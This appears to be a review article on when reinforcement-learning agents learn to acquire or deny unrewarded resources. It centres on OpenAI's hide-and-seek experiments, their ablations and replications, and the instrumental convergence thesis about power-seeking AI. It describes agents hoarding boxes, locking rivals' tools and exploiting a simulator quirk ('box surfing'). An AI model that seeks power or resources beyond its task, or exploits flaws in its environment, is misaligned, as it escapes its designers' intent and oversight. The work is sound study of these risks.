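# Conditions for instrumental resource acquisition in multi-agent reinforcement learning

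## What counts as instrumental resource acquisition

Instrumental resource acquisition is taking, holding or blocking access to something that carries no reward of its own, because doing so raises later reward. Since the late 2000s, writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources. Separately, researchers training agents in simulated worlds have seen some of them drag boxes into barricades, lock equipment away or shut rivals out of a food supply, although they received no direct reward for doing so. Other agents in similar-looking worlds do not learn such behavior. Researchers have proposed several conditions that might explain the difference: opponents that learn, scarcity, useful objects, varied environments, long horizons and scale.

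### One learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, now usually a neural network whose parameters change during training.

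Training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and gives the later ones less weight. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) has the standard formula, which written out is

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. A reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return at γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has no reason to do anything for the sake of later reward.

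An action that earns no reward itself can still raise an agent's expected return. In a hypothetical example, an agent picks apples, each worth 1, from a patch with a gate. While the gate is open, others take some of the apples, and the agent finds one on half of its steps. With the gate closed, it finds one on nine steps out of ten. Closing the gate takes 20 steps, during which the agent picks nothing. With discount factor γ, the expected return is 0.5/(1 − γ) if the agent leaves the gate open and 0.9·γ²⁰/(1 − γ) if it closes it. Closing the gate therefore gives a higher return when 0.9·γ²⁰ is greater than 0.5, which requires γ above roughly 0.97. The value of 0.9·γ²⁰ is about 0.74 at γ = 0.99, so the agent does better to close the gate, but it falls to about 0.32 at γ = 0.95, where the agent does better to keep picking.

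The gate carries no reward in either case. Whether closing it increases the agent's discounted return depends on the harvest with the gate open, the harvest with it closed, the time that closing takes, and γ. Most of the proposed conditions change one of these quantities. Scarcity and competent rivals lower the open-gate harvest, useful objects raise the closed-gate harvest, and a long horizon means a high γ.

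### Several learners

With more than one learner, each agent still has its own policy and rewards, but the next state depends on the joint action of all the agents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case as a partially observable Markov game, in which each agent sees only its own observation. For any one agent, the others are part of the environment. Because they are also learning, that environment is non-stationary, and an action that worked early in training may fail later in the same situation.

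How much the agents' interests clash depends on the rewards. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero whatever the players do, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call every other game general-sum. The ones that matter here are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly conflict and partly agree. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version Zhang and colleagues give, two prisoners serve 2 years each if both lie and 7 years each if both confess. If only one confesses, he serves 1 year and the liar serves 8. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, yet both serve less time if neither confesses than if both do. A shared food supply can create the same problem, since every agent gains by taking more but all lose if the supply collapses.

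In self-play, an agent trains in such games by playing against copies or past versions of itself. This is appealing because the opponent is always about the right strength. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, add that the agent learns to exploit its own errors and so sets itself the task of correcting them.

The same paper introduced the word autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges so that a learner can reach behaviour it would not find from scratch. In an autocurriculum, learning agents produce the series themselves, because they keep creating new problems for one another as they adapt. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Go. If a single player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible, the best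 solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who gets in the way with white stones, turns this into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

One player settles on a strategy, and the other learns the best response to it. That response lowers the value of the first player's strategy, so the first player must learn a new one, and the cycle repeats. Leibo and colleagues call each such change in the relative value of a policy a challenge, and they point out that it makes agents explore without any bonus for exploring. An agent that only tries to do well is pushed into new situations when its old strategy stops working.

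Self-play does not guarantee an autocurriculum that keeps producing new problems. Leibo and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy is replaced by the one that beats it, and after three changes the players are back where they began. Forgetting can cause similar cycles in richer games, because an old policy can return if the newest one has lost the ability to beat it. Successful self-play systems therefore usually draw opponents from a large and varied set of past policies as well as the latest one. An experiment can meet the condition that the opponent learns without meeting the separate condition that its learning keeps producing new problems.

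### Collecting, using and denying

Reports of agents that "seek resources" often run together three kinds of behaviour.

- **Collecting what is rewarded.** An agent walks to an apple worth +1 and picks it up. This is the task itself. An agent that gathers a thousand apples is good at its task, and the number alone is no evidence of anything instrumental.
- **Using an unrewarded object.** An agent pushes a box into a doorway because it does better behind a closed door. The box contributes nothing to the reward except through what it makes possible.
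- **Denying a resource to others.** An agent locks a ramp so that a rival cannot climb over a wall, or removes the rival from the field for a while. It may have no use for the ramp itself; the benefit comes from what the rival can no longer do.

Of the three, only using and denying are instrumental. They can be hard to tell apart from collection in practice because one scene may contain more than one of these behaviors. For example, an agent may remove a rival (denial) and then eat the apples that the rival would have eaten (collection). A rising apple count doesn't distinguish denial from collection, so a study has to count removals as well as apples.

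Whether acquiring a resource counts as instrumental depends on exactly what the agent is rewarded for. Some researchers train agents on intrinsic motivation, which is reward computed from the agent's own experience, such as a bonus for reaching states it has rarely seen. Moving a box produces a new state, so this bonus rewards the movement itself, and an agent that moves a box into a doorway may have no further use for it. A small reward for touching tools, added to speed up learning, creates the same problem. By contrast, in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) rewarded hide-and-seek players for hiding or for seeing, penalized them for straying far outside the play area, and gave them nothing for handling objects.

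A behaviour counts as instrumental resource acquisition here if it passes a test with three parts:

1. The object or act carries no reward of its own.
2. Having the object, or having done the act, raises later return.
3. The behaviour weakens when its usefulness is removed.

The first part can be checked by reading the reward function. The second requires a comparison of the same agents in the same situations with and without the boxes. This is better evidence than finding that successful agents hold boxes, since they may hold them because they are successful and have time to spare. The third part requires an ablation, an experiment that changes one component to see whether the result depends on it. For example, one could retrain the agents with boxes that rivals can see through.

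Retraining the agents matters because a finished policy is fixed. An agent that learned to barricade doors when barricades worked may keep doing so in a world where they are useless, because nothing has yet changed its parameters. Persistence over a few trial games is therefore little evidence of why the behaviour arose. If agents that never found barricades useful at any point in training still barricade doors, the behaviour needs another explanation, perhaps an accident of the physics or a by-product of random movement.

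The type of game also affects how informative a positive result is. In a two-sided zero-sum game, anything that hurts the opponent helps the agent equally, so an effective way of denying the opponent resources benefits the agent almost by definition. In a mixed-motive game, a rival's loss does not in itself benefit the agent, so exclusion is rewarded only if it lets the agent harvest more. Exclusion in a mixed-motive game is therefore more informative about resources, even where the behaviour is cruder.

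### Why behaviour does not settle what an agent wants

An agent that hoards boxes may want them, but at least three different policies would produce the same visible behavior. The first is a set of reflexes. In past games, pushing a box when a door stood open was followed by high reward, so training strengthened that response. The second policy predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the box because it predicts that this will lead to a safer position later. The third has learned to treat having boxes as an end in itself, because boxes and reward always occurred together in training.

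Where boxes are useless, the predicting policy could stop acquiring them at once if its predictions are accurate, while the other two policies would continue until further training changed their behaviour. As long as boxes remain useful, an observer cannot tell the three apart by what they do. The test above therefore covers only what the behaviour depends on during training, not what happens inside the policy. "Instrumental" describes how an act relates to the return, whether or not the agent has worked out that relation.

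### Instrumental convergence and two rival answers

These experiments are of interest because of a wider claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. As Nick Bostrom formulated it in 2012, the thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would help an agent reach its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) had earlier, in *The Basic AI Drives*, included resource acquisition among the drives he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system. He defined a drive as a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His reason, given in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was that more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, even playing chess.

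The instrumental convergence thesis concerns many goals, but most training experiments use one. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps achieve a range of objectives. A hider that builds a fort is evidence of instrumental action, but showing convergence would require varying the reward and finding that agents still seek the same things. There is also some doubt about which aims converge. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to analyze the thesis and found that even randomly selected desires bias a rational agent toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving its desires, neither of which is itself a bias toward gathering resources.

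Baker and colleagues attribute the incentive to acquire resources to competition between agents, while Turner and colleagues attribute it to the structure of the environment. Earlier work had explicitly rewarded agents for using tools, but Baker and colleagues' agents created the incentive by competing. Turner and colleagues prove, without assuming a competing agent, that certain symmetries in the environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

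The apple patch shows how far these answers conflict. Early in training, rivals have not yet found the patch, so the agent keeps nearly its full harvest and closing the gate is not worth the effort. As the rivals learn, the open-gate harvest falls from 0.9 toward 0.5, and at some point closing the gate becomes worthwhile. Competition explains this change, but if the gate kept out frost, a frost that destroyed the same share of the crop would produce the same numbers with no other agent present. Whether an act is worthwhile depends on the environment, and learning rivals are only one of the things that can make it so.

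The case for rivals is stronger on the question of whether training finds the act. Leibo and colleagues stress that complex useful behaviour is extraordinarily unlikely to arise spontaneously, and that learning can only refine what has already occurred. A sequence of slowly improving opponents may break a long chain of actions into steps, each rewarded when the agent reaches it, whereas a frost at full strength from the first day provides no such steps. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal policies and leave the extension to learned policies to future work, so the theorems do not address this question. The informative comparison is therefore with a lone agent that has the same objects and horizon but faces a fixed threat. If it learns to build shelter, a learning opponent was not necessary. If it fails, the reason could be that shelter did not increase reward, or only that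 training never came across it.

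## The hide-and-seek experiments and the strategies that appeared

Much of the case that competition causes resource seeking comes from a single experiment at OpenAI. Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek for hundreds of millions of games. The agents learned strategies that earned no direct reward: the hiders built forts out of boxes, the seekers used ramps to climb into the forts, and the hiders then put the ramps out of use.

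The rules of the games determine much about which objects were worth taking, so they are a better place to start than the recordings. The play looks so purposeful in the recordings that it is easy to read too much into it.

### The rules of the game

Each game takes place on a flat floor in a physics simulator. Each has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and some immovable walls. The layout also varies from game to game.

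An agent can move, grab an object in front of it and drag it along, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. This rule lets a team hold an object for the rest of the game, so hiders can block a doorway with a box that seekers cannot drag aside. Each agent acts on its own observations and memory, and it receives no information about objects it cannot see.

A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 steps (40%) are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. A fort that shelters two hiders therefore does not earn the team +1 while a third is in view.

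The only other term in the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. Agents get no reward for handling objects, so this behaviour passes the first part of the test for instrumental acquisition. Apart from the boundary penalty, the game is zero-sum.

### The value of a fort

An invented example shows how boxes can raise agents' return even when having them earns no reward. Suppose hiders who only run away stay hidden on 30% of the 144 scored steps, and hiders with a fort made of boxes stay hidden on 80%. Without the fort, the team gets +1 on 43.2 steps and −1 on 100.8, for an undiscounted return of −57.6. With the fort, it gets +1 on 115.2 steps and −1 on 28.8, for a return of +86.4. The fort adds 144 points, all from the visibility reward.

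The hiders do much of the building before scoring begins, so the value of building depends on the discount factor, γ. Baker and colleagues set γ at 0.998, which means a reward 96 steps away keeps about 83% of its value. The fort in the example then raises the return, discounted to the first step of the game, from about −41 to about +62. At γ = 0.9, the same reward keeps about 0.004% of its value, and the fort adds roughly 0.0004 to the return.

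In the apple patch described earlier, closing the gate took 20 steps that the agent could have spent picking, so a short-sighted agent did better to leave it open. In hide-and-seek, the hiders get no reward during the preparation phase whatever they do, so they lose none by building. If a fort improves their hiding at all, building it is the better choice at any γ above zero. But a low γ makes this harder to learn, because the advantage of starting to build early becomes too small to detect amid the ordinary variation between games.

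Even a hider with a short horizon would have some reason to move boxes late in the preparation phase. At γ = 0.9, the first scored reward retains 53% of its value when it is six steps away, which may be enough for the agent to learn to pull one nearby box across a doorway. But the agent would have almost no incentive to set out at the first step to fetch several boxes from across the floor. By this arithmetic, a long horizon matters most for projects with many steps.

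The same arithmetic raises the question of how agents learn to build the fort. Baker and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when what follows is better than expected. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation by learning to predict the return from each state. For each action, PPO adds up the later differences between what happened and what the critic predicted. A difference k steps later has weight (γλ)^k, where λ is a second number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead these differences count.

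Baker and colleagues set λ at 0.95, so a prediction error 96 steps later has a weight of only about 0.6%, even though a reward at that distance keeps 83% of its value in the return. They also computed these sums over windows of 160 steps, shorter than a whole game. Most of the credit for early building therefore has to pass through the critic's predictions. Once the critic has learned that a closed fort at the end of preparation tends to precede a good score, its prediction rises as soon as the last box is in place, and the hider gets credit for that push. The hider can then get credit for placing the previous box, because doing so made the last push possible. Hiders can learn a 96-step project in this way, from the last step back to the first, provided that they sometimes come close to finishing it by chance.

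### Six stages

Baker and colleagues identified six stages in the agents' play. Their unit of training is the episode, which is one complete game.

| Stage | Episodes of training | What the team learns | Use or denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders flee | Neither |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | Use |
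| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers move ramps up to a fort and climb over | Use |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | Denial |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | Use |
| Surf defence | After box surfing | Hiders lock every box they can before they build | Denial |

Fort building counts as use because the boxes block the seekers' view of the hiders. It also involves some denial, since the seekers cannot drag away locked boxes or enter the area inside the finished fort. The label depends on what the hiders would lose if the seekers disappeared. They would then have no reason to build, but while seekers are present, the boxes serve the hiders directly.

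The ramps show how an object can become a resource during training. On open floor, a ramp is of little use to a seeker, which can chase hiders without one. Once the hiders shelter behind boxes, the ramp is the way in. The hiders' building therefore made the ramps valuable, and after another 75 million episodes the seekers had learned to use them. The supply of ramps and the reward function had not changed. A list of the objects made before training would not have shown which ones the teams would later compete for.

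Ramp defence is the clearest case of denial. The hiders do not climb the ramps themselves, and moving one to the edge takes preparation time they could have spent on the fort. This would have been wasted effort before the seekers could climb, and the hiders started doing it only about 10 million episodes after the seekers learned to. That order is some evidence for the third part of the test, that the behaviour weakens when it is no longer useful. An ablation would be stronger evidence, because the hiders were also becoming more skilled, and a single training run cannot show whether they began defending the ramps because they needed to or because they had become able to.

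The hiders probably learned ramp defence so quickly because it needed hardly any new skill. They could already drag a box somewhere and lock it, and they only had to do the same to a ramp. Box surfing took about 270 million further episodes. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy in the sequence, and OpenAI acknowledges in its post on the experiment that its researchers did not know the environment supported some of the strategies.

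To surf, a seeker first drags a box over to one of the locked ramps. It then climbs the ramp, steps across onto the box, and grabs it from above. The simulator lets agents move themselves even when they are not standing on the floor, so when the seeker moves towards the fort, the box moves with it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, class this as an exploit of the simulator. It is also a case of incomplete denial, because locking the ramps stopped the seekers from moving them but not from climbing them.

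Surf defence is the stage that looks most like hoarding. Before they build, the hiders lock boxes, including ones they have no plan to use. The earlier games offer a narrower explanation than a learned preference for owning things, which the late games alone might suggest. The seekers had learned to ride loose boxes, so every loose box was now a threat. This explanation covers only what training favoured, not what the network represents internally.

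The hiders also divided the work. While building, each hider tended to bring its own box to the site. During surf defence, teams of two locked about 25% more boxes than lone hiders, and teams of three about 36% more. These increases were far less than proportional to team size, perhaps because the boxes ran out or teammates got in each other's way. Still, they suggest that having too few hiders limited how many boxes a team seized, and nothing in the game rewarded hiders for stopping sooner. Teammates had no reason to compete for boxes because they all received the same reward.

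The six stages alone do not show how much of this needed opponents that learn, because both teams were learning throughout. A scripted seeker that chased well from the first game would also have given the hiders a reason to build. The timing does fit the idea that slowly improving opponents break a long task into learnable steps, since the seekers did not climb into the forts for about 75 million episodes, long enough for the hiders to become good builders.

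### Variants with food

Baker and colleagues changed the hide-and-seek reward function in several further games. These variants are less well known than the main result, but they provide more evidence about which resources agents will seize.

In one variant, the hiders earned reward from food that stayed in a fixed place, and they built their forts around it, where shelter now brought the most reward. Only the boxes are instrumental here, since the food itself is rewarded. If the hiders had learned to build only because the physics made it easy to push boxes into a corner, food in the middle of the floor should have made little difference.

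In a harder variant, food could appear anywhere within a square, so a fort that covered every possible position had to enclose the whole square. Baker and colleagues varied the square's side length relative to that of the play area.

| Side of the food square, relative to the play area | Share of the floor | Training before the larger fort appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.8% | 15 billion samples |
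| 1/5 | 4.0% | 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | 6.3% | It did not appear |

Going from 1/6 to 1/5 lengthened the boundary of the square by 20% and tripled the training needed. Going from 1/6 to 1/4 lengthened it by 50%, and the hiders never built the larger fort. This steep rise in difficulty would be expected if a fort brings little reward until it is nearly closed. Each extra box would then add another step that the hiders must get right before they see most of the benefit, making them less likely to find the whole sequence by chance.

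The missing fort at 1/4 has at least two possible explanations. The agents may have lacked the boxes or the time to enclose so much floor, or a fort may have been useful but the hiders never discovered it during training. Researchers could distinguish between these by arranging the boxes into a fort by hand and measuring whether the hiders then scored better. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the 1/5 run would also have shown no large fort if it had been stopped at 30 billion samples.

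In the food-protection game, the hiders had to keep the seekers away from food. They used boxes to trap the seekers rather than to fence off the food, although fencing was the more obvious plan and they had already built barriers around things. Both plans count as exclusion in the sense used here, because both stop the seekers from reaching the food.

In hindsight, it makes sense that the hiders boxed in the seekers instead of fencing off the food. In the main game, the seekers can't move for the first 96 steps, and a rule like that makes a seeker easy to box in. A seeker also takes up less floor than a scattered food supply, and once it is shut in, the hiders no longer have to guard the food. But this explanation is post hoc, and a slightly different game, with more seekers or fewer boxes, could have favoured fencing off the food.

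The reward alone was enough to predict that the hiders would block the path between the seekers and the food, but not where they would block it. Depending on the game, they shut themselves in, shut the food in, shut the seekers in, or took away the tools that the seekers needed to get past a wall. What they took control of seems to have depended on which of these methods blocked the seekers with the least effort, given the boxes, the time and the physics. Predicting which resource agents will take control of therefore requires knowing these conditions as well as the reward.

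The forts, the best-known part of the result, also appeared partly because the designers enclosed the play area. According to Dharna and colleagues, an early version of the environment had no outer boundary, and some hiders took a piece of wall and kept running away behind it. With unlimited space, this portable cover worked better than a fort. Forts became the better option after the designers added outer walls and the penalty for leaving the play area. Hiders used loose objects for protection in both versions.

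These variants are also relevant to the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns many goals. The agents used boxes whether they were hiding, eating or guarding, which is a small piece of evidence for convergence within this environment. However, three or four related rewards are a narrow sample. Each involves a rival team and a shelter or barrier to keep it out, and movable boxes are the natural material for building one. Baker and colleagues did not set out to sample rewards at random, as the formal versions of the thesis do.

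### How good the behavioural evidence is

The names of the six stages come from people who watched the agents play. To support these labels, Baker and colleagues plotted statistics from three seeds, which are runs of the same training from different random starting points. The statistics were the greatest distance any box or ramp moved and the number of boxes and ramps locked, both during the preparation phase and over the game.

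The seekers cannot move during preparation, so any object that moves then was moved by the hiders. When the forts appeared, the movement and locking of boxes during preparation rose sharply. An increase in ramps locked by the end of preparation is likewise good evidence of ramp defence. Movement in the scored phase is harder to interpret, because if a ramp has moved ten metres, a seeker may have carried it towards a fort or a hider may have dragged it away. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that a measure of total movement leaves out direction. Surfing on a box and pushing it also produce similar totals. Telling them apart requires either a specific measure designed in advance or a person watching the game.

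The reward curve is even less helpful, because in a zero-sum game it shows which team is ahead but little about how. If the seekers get faster at reaching the ramps while the hiders get faster at locking them, the two improvements can cancel, and the average reward stays flat while both policies change considerably. The hiders' reward also kept falling after they discovered surf defence, so someone looking for a sudden recovery would have missed the discovery. Baker and colleagues thought the decline probably continued because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked all the boxes.

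In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) give a simpler example of the same problem. They rewarded three agents for reaching any of three hills and repeated the training 50 times. In two of the runs, the agents earned similar total rewards but spread themselves over the hills differently, a difference that the reward alone would not reveal.

The same researchers, who worked at Google, then checked OpenAI's labels. They used four saved policies that OpenAI had published from its training, labelled as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 stretches of play from each, with two hiders and two seekers, and mixed the recordings together. They then trained a model to group the recordings by behaviour, without giving it the labels or the rewards. Its groups matched OpenAI's labels well.

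Fort building and ramp defence came out slightly closer to each other than ramp use and ramp defence did, even though ramp use comes between them in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that the seekers have trouble finding the hiders during both fort building and ramp defence. On this view, ramp defence partly restores the earlier situation, in which the hiders were safe behind boxes, but gives the hiders an extra task at the start of each game.

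This check answers the concern that the stages exist only in the observer's judgement. It cannot show that training moved in distinct steps, because OpenAI had picked the four policies as good examples of their stages. Policies taken at regular intervals might have shown a gradual change from one style of play to the next. The check also left out box surfing and surf defence.

Three seeds make it unlikely that the whole sequence was a fluke of one starting point, but they are too few to estimate how often training would get as far as box surfing, or how much the figure of 380 million episodes would vary between runs. This matters most for box surfing because agents have to discover a quirk of the simulator to do it. Repetitions by other groups would help if they keep the feature that made the original interesting.

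Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, trained flying agents, and their hiders also learned to shut themselves in behind movable props. Unlike in the original experiment, the hiders received a reward for each door or window they closed, so closing them was part of the task. They also trained on a series of levels that the researchers had arranged in order of difficulty. In a comparison run of 3.3 million steps without these levels, the hiders only ran away. That run was a tiny fraction of the original's length, so it is weak evidence about whether they would have built shelter later. The result shows that a designer can quickly teach agents to build a fort by rewarding the steps involved, but not that agents will build one because it helps them hide.

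Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment more closely in *SRL*, while testing a new system for large-scale training. OpenAI had not released its own training system, so they built theirs independently, but they used the same environment, policy network and PPO settings. Their agents went through running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence in that order. When the researchers doubled the floor area and left the length of the game unchanged, the hiders still learned to lock the ramps, though this took almost twice as long with the same computing power. The repetition is not fully independent, since Yi Wu is an author of both papers. Even so, it makes it unlikely that a hidden peculiarity of OpenAI's training software explains the first four stages.

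The sequence can also appear in a small environment. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports four stages in a version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. There is a single room with one door, games last 80 steps, and every agent can observe everything. Players have far fewer possible plans with only one box and one ramp to take, which may be why the sequence can appear in such a small game.

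Neither of these repetitions reports box surfing or the defence against it. The evidence for the first four stages is therefore fairly solid, but the evidence for the last two, including the one in which hiders lock every box in sight, still comes only from Baker and colleagues' own runs.

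## Which design choices the strategies depended on

The results described so far came from one version of the game and one training setup. Baker and colleagues also retrained the agents after changing parts of both, and these ablations are the best evidence on which conditions the strategies needed.

A strategy may disappear in an ablation because it is no longer useful or because training did not find it. The same two explanations apply to the missing fort around the largest food square. A condition makes acquisition *worthwhile* if, without the condition, having the object would not raise the return. A condition makes acquisition *discoverable* if having the object would raise the return even without the condition, but training would not discover this.

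Some changes, such as the size of the training batch, don't affect what a box can do or how the agents score. If forts disappear when the batch shrinks, they probably became harder to discover. But the opponents learn under the same settings, and poor training can produce weak seekers, which make a fort less valuable. Changes to the walls, boxes or rules can affect both how easily agents discover forts and how valuable forts are. Separating the two effects takes extra evidence, such as the score of hiders in a hand-built fort.

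### Walls, team size and randomness

Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven settings that varied to different degrees from one episode to the next, with the batch size held constant.

| Players a side | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
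| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the sequence is fairly robust as long as training randomises the environment, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. The strategies did not require teammates or a changing supply of boxes, because all six stages still appeared in the third setting, where one hider always played one seeker with seven boxes of the same shapes. Removing only the walls reduced the number of stages from six to four. A general loss of randomness can't explain that drop, because that setting still varied in four of the five respects, while the third setting varied in only two and kept all six stages.

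The settings had either random walls or none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having walls from the effect of varying them. A simpler map that Baker and colleagues also used, the quadrant environment, helps a little. It has one room in the lower right corner, and its inner walls never move. Only the positions of the room's one or two doors change between games. Agents on this map still went from chasing to forts, ramp use and ramp defence, which suggests that walls can have most of their effect without varying much. The absence of box surfing there is less informative, since the map has only two boxes and the hiders use them to block the doors.

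The effect of starting positions is harder to judge because Baker and colleagues fixed them only in the last setting, which had no walls, and the comparable setting with random starts had already fallen to two stages. The table therefore doesn't show whether all six stages would survive fixed starting positions on a map with walls. Going from 1–3 players to one removes both the extra players and the variation in their number, so their effects can't be separated either. Baker and colleagues also give a single outcome for each setting, without a training length or a spread across seeds. In the main runs, box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, so a setting that stopped at four stages may have needed more training.

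Counting stages also exaggerates the effect of some design changes. Each stage creates the incentive for the next, so a change that prevents one strategy can also prevent all the later ones, even if it has no direct effect on them.

### What walls contribute

Existing walls reduce how much hiders have to build. In a room with one door, a single box can complete a shelter, while on open floor the hiders have to close every side. Walls therefore reduce the preparation time a fort requires, which raises its net value, and they also shorten the sequence of actions that agents have to discover during training.

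The movable shields suggest that the value of building a fort changed as well. On open floor, a hider can back away from a seeker while holding a box between them. The box covers only one direction, which is enough against one seeker but not against three approaching from different sides. This would explain why hiders settled for shields in one-against-one games without walls but went on to build forts when team sizes varied. On this reading, the lone hiders used shields because they took less work than forts and protected them about as well, not because the hiders failed to discover forts.

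Another possible explanation is the amount of work involved, since a lone hider has to fetch every box of a free-standing fort within 96 steps, while three hiders can fetch one each. To separate the two explanations, researchers could build a fort for a lone hider and compare how well it scores with the fort and with a shield against the same seeker. Under either explanation, the hider takes hold of an unrewarded object because it helps the hider stay out of sight. Without walls, games with one to three players a side still reached the contest over ramps, but one-against-one games never did. Agents made some instrumental use of boxes in all seven settings.

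Hiders can build forts without walls to lean them on. In the food variant where food reappeared in different places, three hiders learned to enclose a food area one-fifth as wide as the floor, although the floor was empty and had no outside walls. They had eight long boxes and a reason to stay in one place, because running away with a shield would have meant leaving the food behind.

### Long boxes and shared locks

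In the standard game, at least three of the boxes are elongated. Baker and colleagues found that changing this minimum can drastically increase the amount of training the agents need. A shelter takes more boxes to build when the boxes are shorter, so hiders are less likely to build one by chance, which could explain the effect. Suppose that a shelter needs 12 metres of barrier, and that a hider moving at random puts each box in a useful place one time in ten. Three 4-metre boxes would all end up in place once in 1,000 games, but the eight needed if boxes were 1.5 metres long would do so only once in 100 million. Over 25 million games, the hiders would build a complete shelter by chance about 25,000 times with the long boxes and probably not at all with the short ones.

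These figures are invented. They get the direction of the difference right but probably overstate its size, because a half-finished barrier already blocks some lines of sight and earns some reward. Longer boxes also leave more preparation time to spare, so they affect the fort's value as well as the chance that agents discover it.

Training also needed far more experience when Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, probably because teammates could no longer undo one another's locks. Early in training, hiders often lock boxes in bad places, and if only the hider that locked a box can release it, the others have to build around the mistake.

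Agents can keep a tool from their rivals without locking it. On the quadrant map, where boxes can be locked but ramps can't, the hiders learned to drag the ramp into their room and block the doors with the boxes, so the seekers had nothing to climb. In one recorded game, one hider fetched the ramp while the other pulled a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. The hiders had a reason to withhold the ramp because the seekers could climb, whether or not the ramp could be locked.

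### The size of the training batch

With the default settings, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes of 240 steps each, or 31.7 billion frames, which took 34 hours. The earlier figure of about 110 million episodes comes from Baker and colleagues' account of when each strategy appeared in the main runs. The neural network was small, with 1.6 million parameters, so training was demanding mainly because of the amount of play it required.

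A batch is the recorded play that the algorithm uses to compute one update of the network. The default batch contained 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive steps, or 640,000 steps. Larger batches shortened training because the algorithm needed fewer updates. Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks only slightly changed the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence. Training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks.

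A sharp limit of this kind makes sense if useful events are rare. Suppose that one chunk in 10,000 shows a hider moving a box in a way that later helps it. A batch of 64,000 chunks contains 6.4 examples on average, and almost every batch contains at least one. A batch of 8,000 contains 0.8 on average, and 45% of batches contain none. An update without an example can still change how the agent handles boxes, but only through noise, so the network may lose what it learned from earlier examples before it sees another. The random error in an update also grows as the batch shrinks, doubling when the batch is a quarter of the size.

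The delay between building and scoring makes this worse. PPO gives so little weight to rewards 96 steps later that an early push receives only a weak direct signal. Averaging over a large batch is one way to distinguish that signal from noise.

The failure at small batch sizes is weak evidence about incentives, because the boxes, rules and reward were the same at 8,000 chunks as at 64,000, and a good fort would have hidden the hiders just as well. A researcher who had tried only the smaller batches might have concluded that competition doesn't lead agents to seize objects. A batch of 16,000 chunks may be too small only for this training recipe. Smaller batches often work better with smaller updates, so if Baker and colleagues kept the same learning rate throughout, the failed runs might have succeeded with a lower one.

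These tests also did not vary two of the proposed conditions. Baker and colleagues list a single discount factor, 0.998, so the ablations do not show how much a long horizon mattered. Both teams kept learning in every run, so the ablations cannot show whether a learning opponent was necessary.

### What the critic can see

The critic is used only during training, so it can be given information that the agents lack. By default, it receives the whole state of the game, including objects behind walls. Baker and colleagues compared this with a masked critic, which receives only what the agent can see. With the same computing budget, agents trained with the masked critic did not progress beyond ramp use.

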